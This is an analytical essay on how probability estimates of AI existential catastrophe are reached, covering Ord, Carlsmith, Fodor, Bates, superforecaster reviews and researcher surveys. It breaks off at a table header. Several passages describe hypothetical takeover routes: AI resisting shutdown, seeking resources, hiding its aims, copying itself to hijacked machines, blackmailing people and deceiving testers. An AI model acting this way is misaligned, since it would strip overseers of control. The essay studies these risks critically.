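# How well founded are longtermist estimates of AI catastrophe?

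## What the one-in-ten estimate says and how it was reached

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It rests partly on how long humanity could last. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that Homo sapiens has existed for about 200,000 years, that a typical species lasts about a million, and that the Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 500 million or more. If humanity lasts anything like that long, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and if an event cut that future short, the loss would be far greater than the deaths it caused at the time.

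Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, is about existential catastrophes, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. On Ord's account, the catastrophe happens when humanity passes the point of no return, which may be well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the last date on which launching a deflection mission or stockpiling food could still have helped.

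Other researchers prefer narrower outcomes, largely so that someone can check whether they have happened. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 counted humanity as extinct once its population fell below 5,000, and defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. The Black Death may have killed one in ten people worldwide, which puts it near the threshold for a global catastrophe, yet civilisation in Europe carried on. A permanent world dictatorship might kill comparatively few people and still be an existential catastrophe.

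The probabilities people give for these outcomes are credences, meaning degrees of belief expressed as numbers. Someone with a credence of one in ten in an event thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. A credence may be based on good data or on no data at all.

Small differences in the estimated probability of AI catastrophe can matter a good deal. Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1% saves over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Longtermists also count future generations, which makes the stakes of every existential risk vastly larger. They therefore rank AI against asteroids or nuclear war mostly by how probable each catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it.

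### The estimates

Ord's book contains a table of his best guesses of the risks over the next hundred years. Rob Wiblin read it out to him in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values, at one in ten, and the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. His estimates are about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, one in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and one in a million for asteroids and comets. The total, including miscellaneous and unforeseen risks, is one in six.

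AI accounts for about ten of the roughly seventeen percentage points in that total, as James Fodor notes in his *Critical Review of The Precipice*. Doubts about the AI figure therefore apply to most of the book's overall estimate. If the true number were one in a hundred, engineered pandemics would be more than three times as dangerous as AI, and a longtermist who followed the table would have to reconsider which problem to put first.

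The numbers also rest on different kinds of evidence. Astronomers believe they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and they have plotted their orbits. Humanity's survival so far also limits how high the total risk from natural hazards could be. If the risk of extinction had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk cannot be much above one in 10,000 a century. There is no comparable catalogue or long survival record for estimating the risk from AI.

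Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the table holds "my own subjective estimates", which he kept apart from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that he did not expect his few pages on each risk to compel anyone to accept his number. He published the numbers anyway because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only with words like "serious". People might call a one-in-a-million risk serious, since the similar chance of dying on a drive to the shops is enough to justify a seat belt. Readers would want to know whether he meant that or something much higher.

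### A half times a fifth

In the same interview Ord broke his AI figure into two parts. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of its future. The remaining 20% is a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that some earlier event has happened, here the arrival of AI that surpasses people. The calculation is then

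P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% rests on surveys. In the book's chapter on AI, which Nautilus printed as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), Ord cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. On average they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would outdo people at every kind of work, and at lower cost. Ord says that members of the public give about the same odds for this century, and that anyone with a wildly different number should have to justify it. His figure is, if anything, low for the evidence he cites, because a group that gives 50% by 2061 ought to give some way above 50% by 2120.

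The 20% is Ord's own judgment. He gives several reasons for it, which do different work.

He begins with an analogy. Humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their intelligence and the ability to communicate and cooperate that comes with it. An AI that exceeded people in those respects would remove that advantage. On its own, this shows only that humanity might lose control, since there could be many ways of keeping it.

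The book's chapter then explains why keeping it might be hard. Ord had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them, until it gets good at reaching high-reward states. Designers must either write down what earns reward or have the system learn it. Human values are too complex and subtle to write down, Ord argues, and researchers were not close to inferring them in full from behaviour. People also disagree and change their minds. At best, the system would have a flawed copy of human values, and some developers would be aiming at profit or victory in war anyway.

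A capable system maximising a flawed reward would have reason to resist its makers, because it would receive no more reward if they switched it off and less if they edited its reward. It would also have reason to seek resources, which help with almost any goal, and to hide these aims until people could no longer stop it. Ord stresses that none of this requires fear, resentment or a survival instinct.

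Ord also describes how such a system might take control, to answer the objection that software cannot act physically. It could copy itself to thousands of insecure computers, assemble a network of hijacked machines, steal money, then pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things using only the internet. The system might then improve its own intelligence or manipulate the leaders of major powers. Ord presents this scenario as a lower bound on what is possible, and says that the case for existential risk from AI is "clearly speculative".

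Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that nobody would finish building such a system if the danger were so clear. Ord replied that nuclear weapons were obviously dangerous too, but people built them anyway because of strategic incentives. He expected the arguments about AI to remain uncertain, so some developers would put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the low estimates would be the ones to go ahead.

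This explains how a catastrophe could happen, but not why its probability would be 20% rather than 2% or 60%. To support that figure, Ord relies on two further considerations. One is testimony from the people trying to align AI with human values, who "are finding it extremely difficult" and are not very hopeful. That is relevant evidence, though people seldom take up alignment research unless the problem already worries them.

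The other is about where to start when there is little evidence. Ord rejects the habit of assigning a radical claim a tiny probability and demanding proof. He thinks this convention helps keep false results out of science but is a poor way to form beliefs. If AI surpasses humanity, he sees no reason to start near zero, and suggests that the chance of people losing control is somewhere between 5% and 95%. Koehler objected that this reasoning could justify alarm about anything mysterious enough. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone is not enough, and said that the analogy with human intelligence is part of what sets AI apart.

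Taken at face value, this argument supports any overall risk from 2.5% to 47.5%, which are 5% and 95% multiplied by the one-half chance of arrival. One in ten is only one of many numbers in that range. The 2016 survey helps a little in choosing among them, because it asked about outcomes as well as dates. Half the respondents put at least a 5% chance on the long-term impact of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Ord rightly finds it remarkable that so many researchers would say this about their own field's goal. But 5% is a quarter of his conditional risk. Someone who took both parts of the calculation from the typical respondent would get a figure closer to one in forty than one in ten.

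That would probably not trouble Ord much. When Wiblin suggested that 95% confidence in a good outcome would be a strong claim, Ord called it strong but "not an unreasonable claim", and said an overall risk of 2% was not very different from his own 10%. Moving from 2% to 10% raises the odds from 1:49 to 1:9, which does not take much evidence. An observation about five and a half times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one would be enough. Ord also thought the right actions would be similar at either level of risk, and in the book he extends the point to one in a hundred.

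### What Ord did and did not claim

Ord warns readers in the book not to take the numbers as "completely objective" or precise. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

Ord's figures also allow for humanity's response. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, his total for the century would be about one in three instead of one in six. He expects near misses and visible advances to make people take the risks more seriously as the technologies mature. The one in ten is therefore partly a forecast about politics. A reader who shares Ord's view of the technology but expects less of governments should have a higher number. Ord has already counted people's reaction to the danger, so it is not a reason to lower his estimate.

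Ord's one in ten is his probability of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and this is perhaps the most commonly missed point about the estimate. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk", he said in the 2020 interview. He thought it unclear whether even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. A future in which people survived only for the AI's purposes would still count as an existential catastrophe. Even Wiblin, a sympathetic host with the book in front of him, introduced the table as the chance of each risk causing human extinction.

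### Aird's two complaints

Michael Aird, then working on existential risk with the group Convergence Analysis, wrote one of the more careful early responses, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). He welcomed the table, partly because it lets people see exactly where they disagree with Ord, but raised two problems.

The first is that a factor of three looks far too narrow. Aird joked that the estimates could perhaps easily be off by a factor of three, and possibly by ten to fifty. More seriously, he doubted that even a decade of thought would settle their order of magnitude. If the estimate is one in ten, the true risk could be a hundred times lower but at most ten times higher.

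A commenter on Aird's post suggested a more modest reading. If Ord was rounding to the nearest power of ten, "a factor of 3" just means that he had the right power of ten, because the halfway point between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Ord later said that he had usually rounded in this way. This may explain where the phrase came from, but it does not show that he had the right power of ten, which is what Aird was questioning.

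Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he imagines the probability a much better-informed person would assign, spreads his belief over a broad range of values for it, and reports the average. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 46% and a four-in-five chance that it is 1%. The average is 10%, although this person is sure that 10% is wrong. So a precise-looking estimate is compatible with enormous uncertainty about the danger. The factor of three would then describe how far the average might move, and Aird's complaint is strongest if readers take it to describe the danger itself. Ord accepts that new evidence could shift the big, uncertain numbers most.

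Aird's other complaint is that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean any or all of the following:

- systems that do not try to do what their operators want
- systems that do try, and make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve their operators against everyone else's interests
- systems that serve what humanity believes it values, when its true values are different
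- systems without goals of their own that cause harm indirectly, for example by upsetting the nuclear balance

Ord's chapter is mostly about the first of these, an AI that seizes control. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI, without saying whether the one in ten includes them. If it does not, the other routes must be either negligible or missing from the table. Aird notes that a risk would have to be very small to count as negligible in a table that includes a risk of one in a billion. He thought at least the first four could contribute substantially, in which case the total risk from AI might be higher than Ord's figure.

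The boundary has not become clearer since. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast recorded more than five years after the book, Ord described four kinds of AI catastrophe: takeover by an AI, takeover by people using AI, extinction through weapons that AI helped someone develop, and a gradual loss of human control as AI systems outcompete people economically. He did not know which posed the most risk. An AI-assisted bioweapon would be the third kind, but in a 2024 talk he had discussed the same danger under pandemics, so anyone updating the table would need to decide which row it goes in.

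### Has the number changed?

Ord returned to his estimates in that talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, on 4 February 2024. When he wrote the book, the leading candidates for general AI were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, trained by reinforcement learning to beat an opponent. Language models had since taken their place, and Ord thought this changed the problem.

In their basic form, language models predict text and do not pursue goals, so the book's central scenario did not directly apply to them. Ord still expected that people could build agents out of them. The models had also been trained on about a trillion words of human writing, including many judgments about how people treat one another. In 2020 it was unclear how anyone would get enough information about human values into a machine, but by 2024 Ord thought the difficulty was getting the machine to act on those values. He also speculated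 that the abilities of systems trained on human text might level off around the human range.

Ord saw the race between AI companies as bad news. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were already competing, and in 2023 Microsoft and Google joined in earnest, with Google's search business at stake. Language models need so much computing power that the once cautious labs had come to depend on large corporate partners, who wanted products quickly. Ord feared that companies would release riskier systems, resist regulation, and find it harder to stop if a system began to look dangerous. He weighed this against the sudden interest of governments, which included a first international summit and new safety institutes in Britain and America.

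All of this bears on the conditional risk, with some of it suggesting a higher risk and some a lower one. Ord repeated the 2020 figures without updating them, saying that "none of them have moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For AI he saw many changes "but no clear direction for the overall risk".

In 2025 Wiblin asked Ord, in another interview for 80,000 Hours, whether his one-in-ten estimate had drifted up or down. "I'm not sure", Ord answered. He described the turn to language models as an unplanned gift, but said he had seen evidence that the companies would cut corners to win. Part of the benefit from language models had been lost by that November, when Ord said in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that developers had added reinforcement learning to the text training. He said this was helping models surpass the human level in areas with checkable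 answers, such as mathematics and coding. It also made them "more like agents again", and some models were reasoning about how to deceive the people testing them. He now considered the case for AI risk less speculative than in 2020, though still contentious among experts.

Of the inputs to the estimate, the chance of arrival has changed most clearly. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defined this as AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the speed of scientific progress. This milestone differs slightly from the one in his 2020 calculation but is at least as demanding, so an even chance of reaching it by 2038 implies a much better than even chance of arrival by 2120. If the chance of arrival is now 90%, the old conditional risk of one in five gives a total risk of 18%. For the total to stay at one in ten, the conditional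 risk would have to fall to about one in nine. Wiblin's summary of the interview gives Ord's date but no new risk figure. The one-in-ten figure that people still quote dates from 2020, and Ord worked it out with game-playing agents in mind.

### Comparing it with other figures

People use "p(doom)", the probability of doom, for quite different claims. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put this at more than 10% "within the next decade". This sounds like Ord's estimate but is much more alarming, because it covers a narrower outcome and a period about a tenth as long. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's words but then mistakenly describes them as a prediction for 2030.

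Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, gives much lower numbers for AI killing about a billion people. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had proven records on shorter-range questions, were also far below Ord, at under 1%, but they were asked about extinction by 2100. These figures differ partly because of real disagreement and partly because the questions were different.

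| Estimate | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Conditional on AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | No |
| Ord, 2020, second factor | 1 in 5 | Humanity loses control of its future | Next 100 years | Yes |
| AI researchers, 2016 | At least 5%, for half of them | "Extremely bad" long-term impact | None | Yes |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | No |
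| Hinton, 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | "Doom" | None given | Not stated |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | Under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | No |

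## Estimates made by multiplying the steps of an argument

Ord's calculation had two steps, and he had only general reasons for the second, the one-in-five chance of people losing control. Other writers have split that step further, hoping that smaller questions would be easier to answer. They list the events that lead to a catastrophe, estimate the chance of each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three events the rule is

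P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This holds for any three events, related or not, but the conditions are hard to take fully into account. Someone estimating the last term has to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened and consider what else would probably be true there.

Splitting a risk in this way is standard practice in engineering. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends it for AI because assessors can model small, specific questions and write down their evidence for each. An engineer studying a reactor can often look up how frequently a type of pump has failed, but there are no such records for the steps towards an AI takeover, so each number is a judgment.

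### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers only the danger that AI agents escape human control and seek power for themselves, and leaves out people misusing AI. These agents outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

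| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such agents are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
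| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figure for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He does not argue for it in the report. He has some doubt about incentives because collections of narrow systems, none of them a strategic planner, might do most of the work people want done.

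On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith asks whether an agent that behaves well in the situations it actually meets will be much harder to build than one that misbehaves in those situations but looks good enough to release. This is a less demanding standard than never seeking power under any circumstances, which he expects to be very hard to achieve. Even the lower standard might be much harder to meet, because developers search for systems that score well on some measure without directly controlling the goals those systems end up with. But training might remove most of the visible power-seeking, and ordinary testing should catch many bad systems. An agent could pass the tests by pretending, but only if its goals gave it a reason to seek release and nobody noticed the pretense.

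The probability given to this step depends a good deal on its wording. The closest claim to Carlsmith's in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones. A reader could be 90% sure of that and still agree with Carlsmith's 40%, because only a few such systems are needed to make the review's claim true.

Carlsmith thinks somebody will probably release unsafe agents if they are tempting to release, because developers vary in how careful they are and he is pessimistic about international coordination. He still gives a 35% chance of avoiding a trillion dollars of damage, mainly because smaller accidents might frighten people into acting before then.

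The first four premises multiply to about 14%. Hadshar's summary of the 2022 forecasting tournament, written with its organisers, lists this number beside forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity. The two are not comparable, because the 14% is for AI causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

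He gives disempowerment only 40% because he recognizes that a trillion dollars of damage is far short of the permanent loss of human control. He thinks the situation would look dire by then, but the world might still respond effectively. He says he has not thought much about the 95% he gives the last step.

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises and gets about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for cases where power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe without satisfying every premise. He calls the numbers unstable. His central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low and high values for the premises gives a range from about 1% to 40%.

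In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He gave no reasons and left the six numbers unchanged, so readers cannot tell which premise he had become more worried about. Modest increases in several of them would double the estimate. For example, raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46% gives 10.4%. Treating the premises about timelines and incentives as certain, and leaving the other four unchanged, gives 9.9%.

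### A figure a hundred times lower

James Fodor used the same method in his 2020 critique of *The Precipice*. He complained that nobody could scrutinise Ord's estimate of one in ten because Ord had not shown how he reached it. Fodor set out four steps of his own. He gave a 50% chance to AGI arriving within a century, and 10% each to the AI acquiring the power to dominate humanity, having a reason to do so, and either killing everyone or keeping control for good.

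0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor's steps for AI multiply to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Hadshar's summary gives this as 0.0005%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the decimal 0.0005. Fodor also multiplied five steps for engineered pandemics and got two in a million, compared with Ord's one in thirty.

Carlsmith's 5% is about a hundred times Fodor's figure. Their steps differ, but roughly matching them shows where the gap comes from. Their probabilities for the timeline step differ by a factor of only 1.3. Carlsmith's premises on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures multiply to 21%, about twice Fodor's 10% for AI having a reason to take over. The remaining factor of 38 comes from their estimates of whether AI that tried to take over would succeed and stay in charge. Carlsmith's disempowerment and catastrophe premises multiply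 to 38%, while Fodor's steps for gaining and keeping power multiply to 1%.

Neither Fodor nor Carlsmith has data on this. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who rose to enormous power. Fodor replies that they did it by taking over existing organisations and winning followers' loyalty, which he thinks would be hard for software without a body. He also expects a superintelligent agent's aims to change over time, as people's do, so its rule might not be permanent. Carlsmith argues from incentives, saying that competition puts developers who invest in safety at a disadvantage, and that an agent might behave well long after its release, until it was likely to win. These considerations are sensible, but it is hard to see how they support an estimate of 40% rather than 10%.

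Fodor's result also depends on how he turned words into numbers. He judged each of his last three steps "unlikely" and took this to mean 10%. Using 20% instead would have given an answer of 0.4%, and using 30% would have given 1.35%. He warned readers not to take the estimates very seriously.

In a comment on the critique, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the four steps probabilities of 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%, which multiply to about 1.2%. He put the second step at only 5% because he expected many AI systems rather than a single dominant one. When he reworded the middle steps so that many systems could seize power together, his total rose to 8%. He put permanence at 99%, compared with Fodor's 10%, because he saw little reason to hope that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later relent. Shah's view seems more plausible here, since an AI's aims can change without changing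 in humanity's favour.

Another critique of Ord's book came from the Red Team Challenge, an exercise in criticising influential work in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A team of four spent seven weeks on the chapter that compares the risks. They doubted that even experts' intuitions about unprecedented events deserve much trust, because nobody gets feedback on them. Splitting an estimate into steps does not remove that problem, since each step also requires an intuition.

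Their other main complaint was about how Ord uses his numbers. When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, he recommends dividing resources among them in proportion to their size. The critics thought people did have some idea which were easier, since preventing pandemics is largely a matter of engineering and policy, whereas the AI problem is poorly understood. They thought money might therefore do more good against pandemics, even though Ord rates them the smaller risk. They also found no rule for combining Ord's other considerations, such as how soon a disaster might strike.

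They proposed investing instead in resilience, meaning the food, medicine and knowledge that would let survivors recover from any disaster, predicted or not. That makes sense for a pandemic, but it would help much less against an AI that was still there and acting to stay in power.

### What the reviewers changed

A dozen reviewers read Carlsmith's report and put their own probabilities on its argument. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the highest, more than 77%. The median was about 3%.

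Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review it. They first worked alone, writing reviews and estimating each premise. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their estimates, and more superforecasters joined. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median final forecast for each question. The table compares these medians with the answers of Carlsmith, Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

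| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the above | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

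The superforecasters rated the early premises as more likely than Carlsmith did, and the late ones as far less likely. They thought it twice as likely as he did that the world would reach a point where dangerous agents are easier to build than safe ones (42% against 21%). If that happened, they put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 0.5%, while he put it at 25%. They differed most on disempowerment, to which he gave eight times the probability they did. As with Fodor, the main disagreement was about whether people could stop AI systems that had already begun to misbehave.

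Their 40% for the last premise looks odd, because that premise assumes humanity has permanently lost power. But whether a future run by AI would be bad is partly an ethical question, and a good record of forecasting elections does not make someone an authority on ethics. Replacing their 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their estimates only to 0.5%.

In answer to further questions from Good Judgment, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. This is more than double the 1% they gave Carlsmith's scenario, but it covers 130 more years.

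Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' lower estimates. Few of the written reviews persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust raw numbers on such long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. That seems about right, since he should count a lower figure from the superforecasters against his view if he would have counted a higher one as support, as he presumably would.

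### The average risk and the typical world

Carlsmith multiplied a single number for each step, though he was unsure of each one. In 2022, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* by Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued that using single numbers hides something important. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, which had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was developed.

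As a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe requires three things, each of which has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. The two chances are equally likely to be the correct one, and learning which is correct for one requirement gives no information about the others. There are then eight equally likely combinations.

| Premises with a 90% chance | Number of cases | Risk of catastrophe |
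|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same result as giving each premise a probability of 50% and multiplying. Yet the risk is under 1% in half the cases, and the single worst case accounts for nearly three quarters of the average. One low probability is enough to make the product low, because none of the other probabilities can be greater than one.

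To apply this to AI, Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least somewhat expert. They answered questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that AGI is invented. Multiplying the average answers to each question gave 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick a random respondent's answer to each question separately, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper on the apparent absence of alien civilisations, which Ord co-wrote with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler.

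About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%. It assumes that AGI arrives, so the comparable estimate from Ord is his one in five, which makes the same assumption, rather than his unconditional one in ten.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives very small values much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the three-premise example, the geometric mean would be about 3%, depending on the version used. But somebody deciding what to do needs the ordinary average. If an insurer charged £3 for a policy that pays £100 if the catastrophe in the example happens, it would lose £9.50 per policy on average, because the catastrophe happens 12.5% of the time. Several readers made this objection, and the ordinary average of Bates's simulations was 9.6%.

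Bates replied that the distribution mattered more than any single summary of it. This has some merit, because if the danger is either tiny or enormous, it is worth a lot of effort to find out which before deciding how much to give up for safety. The survey results also suggest which step to investigate. Experts and other respondents mostly agreed, except on the probability that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 76% on average and the whole group at 57%.

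A more serious problem is that the simulation treats the answers as independent. If a single unknown fact determined the probabilities of all three premises in the earlier example, so that they were either all 10% or all 90%, the risk would still be under 1% half the time, but the average would rise from 12.5% to 36.5%.

Something like this is plausible for AI, since sudden progress would probably make alignment harder, warnings fewer and recovery less likely. People's opinions on the different premises are also correlated. One commenter imagined an optimist who gives each of six premises 10% and a pessimist who gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Bates's method of shuffling answers together would instead give an average of 2.6%, taken mostly over combinations that neither of them believes.

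Bates admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but thought the survey answers were independent enough. A simple check is to multiply each person's own answers together instead of shuffling answers between people. When Bates did this, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%, so the shuffling had removed nearly half of the average risk. Without it, the survey's average is slightly higher than the Future Fund's 15%. The survey is therefore a poor reason for decision-makers to lower their estimates, even if many of the possible worlds are fairly safe.

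### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps tends to give estimates that are too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, the journalist Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to clear six hurdles with roughly even odds at each. But if Trump cleared the first three, he would be a stronger candidate than he had first seemed, so Silver should have given him much better than even odds on the later ones.

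Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's three reasons for the error. People do not update enough on the earlier stages having happened. They overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, five stages at 90% each multiply to about 59%.

Harms was responding to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had listed five ways humanity might escape and given them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that people also make the opposite mistake, finding a detailed story convincing and forgetting that every detail has to be true.

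Carlsmith also worries that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it assumes, and he suspects that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong. Someone who asks only whether AI will take over may picture one vivid sequence of events and not notice that it depends on, say, nobody reacting to a trillion dollars of damage.

Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of risk. Harms imagines someone who is asked, for each of the next hundred years, whether humanity will survive superintelligence, and who answers 99% every time because it sounds modest. Together, those answers imply a 63% chance of extinction. The effect of multiplying depends on which outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. In Carlsmith's model that outcome is catastrophe, while in Soares's, as the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*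 describes it, any one of several failures is enough for disaster, so survival requires avoiding them all. Both are legitimate ways to set out the problem, and a careful estimator should get the same answer from each.

One test of the bias's size is Carlsmith's shorter version of his argument, which has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gives about 5%. It is a weak test, as he concedes, because he had grown used to the longer version. Better evidence comes from people who gave both an overall estimate and a probability for each premise. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Bates's respondents averaged 23.2% when asked directly, against 18.7% by multiplication. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their premises, though multiplying medians can distort a group's answer even if every member is consistent.

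All of these gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky predicts. They do not prove that the direct answers are the accurate ones, since those could be too high for the reason Bentham's Bulldog gives. Except for the superforecasters' gap, they are also far too small to explain why one reviewer's estimate is near zero and another's is above 77%.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought the fallacy had probably made even this a little low, but agreed that the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% came mostly from different beliefs about AI. He thought a system that could reason deeply enough to design working nanomachines could kill everyone before anybody could respond. He also thought there might be little warning, because a system that got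 90% of the way to such a design would not have 90% of the power.

Carlsmith answered that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve, and that scenarios of sudden takeover are harder to construct without nanotechnology or unlimited hacking. If Soares is right about the jump, a trillion-dollar accident that people survive and learn from is unlikely ever to happen, and Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is much too low. If AI instead improves more gradually, as aeroplanes did, there should be time to correct mistakes, and the superforecasters' 5% is easier to defend.

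## Surveys of AI researchers

Whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually is partly a technical question, which is one reason to ask the people who build it. Defenders of estimates like Ord's also cite surveys of AI researchers because few of these researchers are likely to be longtermists. If they too see a serious chance of catastrophe, the worry is not confined to longtermists.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, ran the 2016 survey that Ord used and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, Grace's team tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. They offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

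Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
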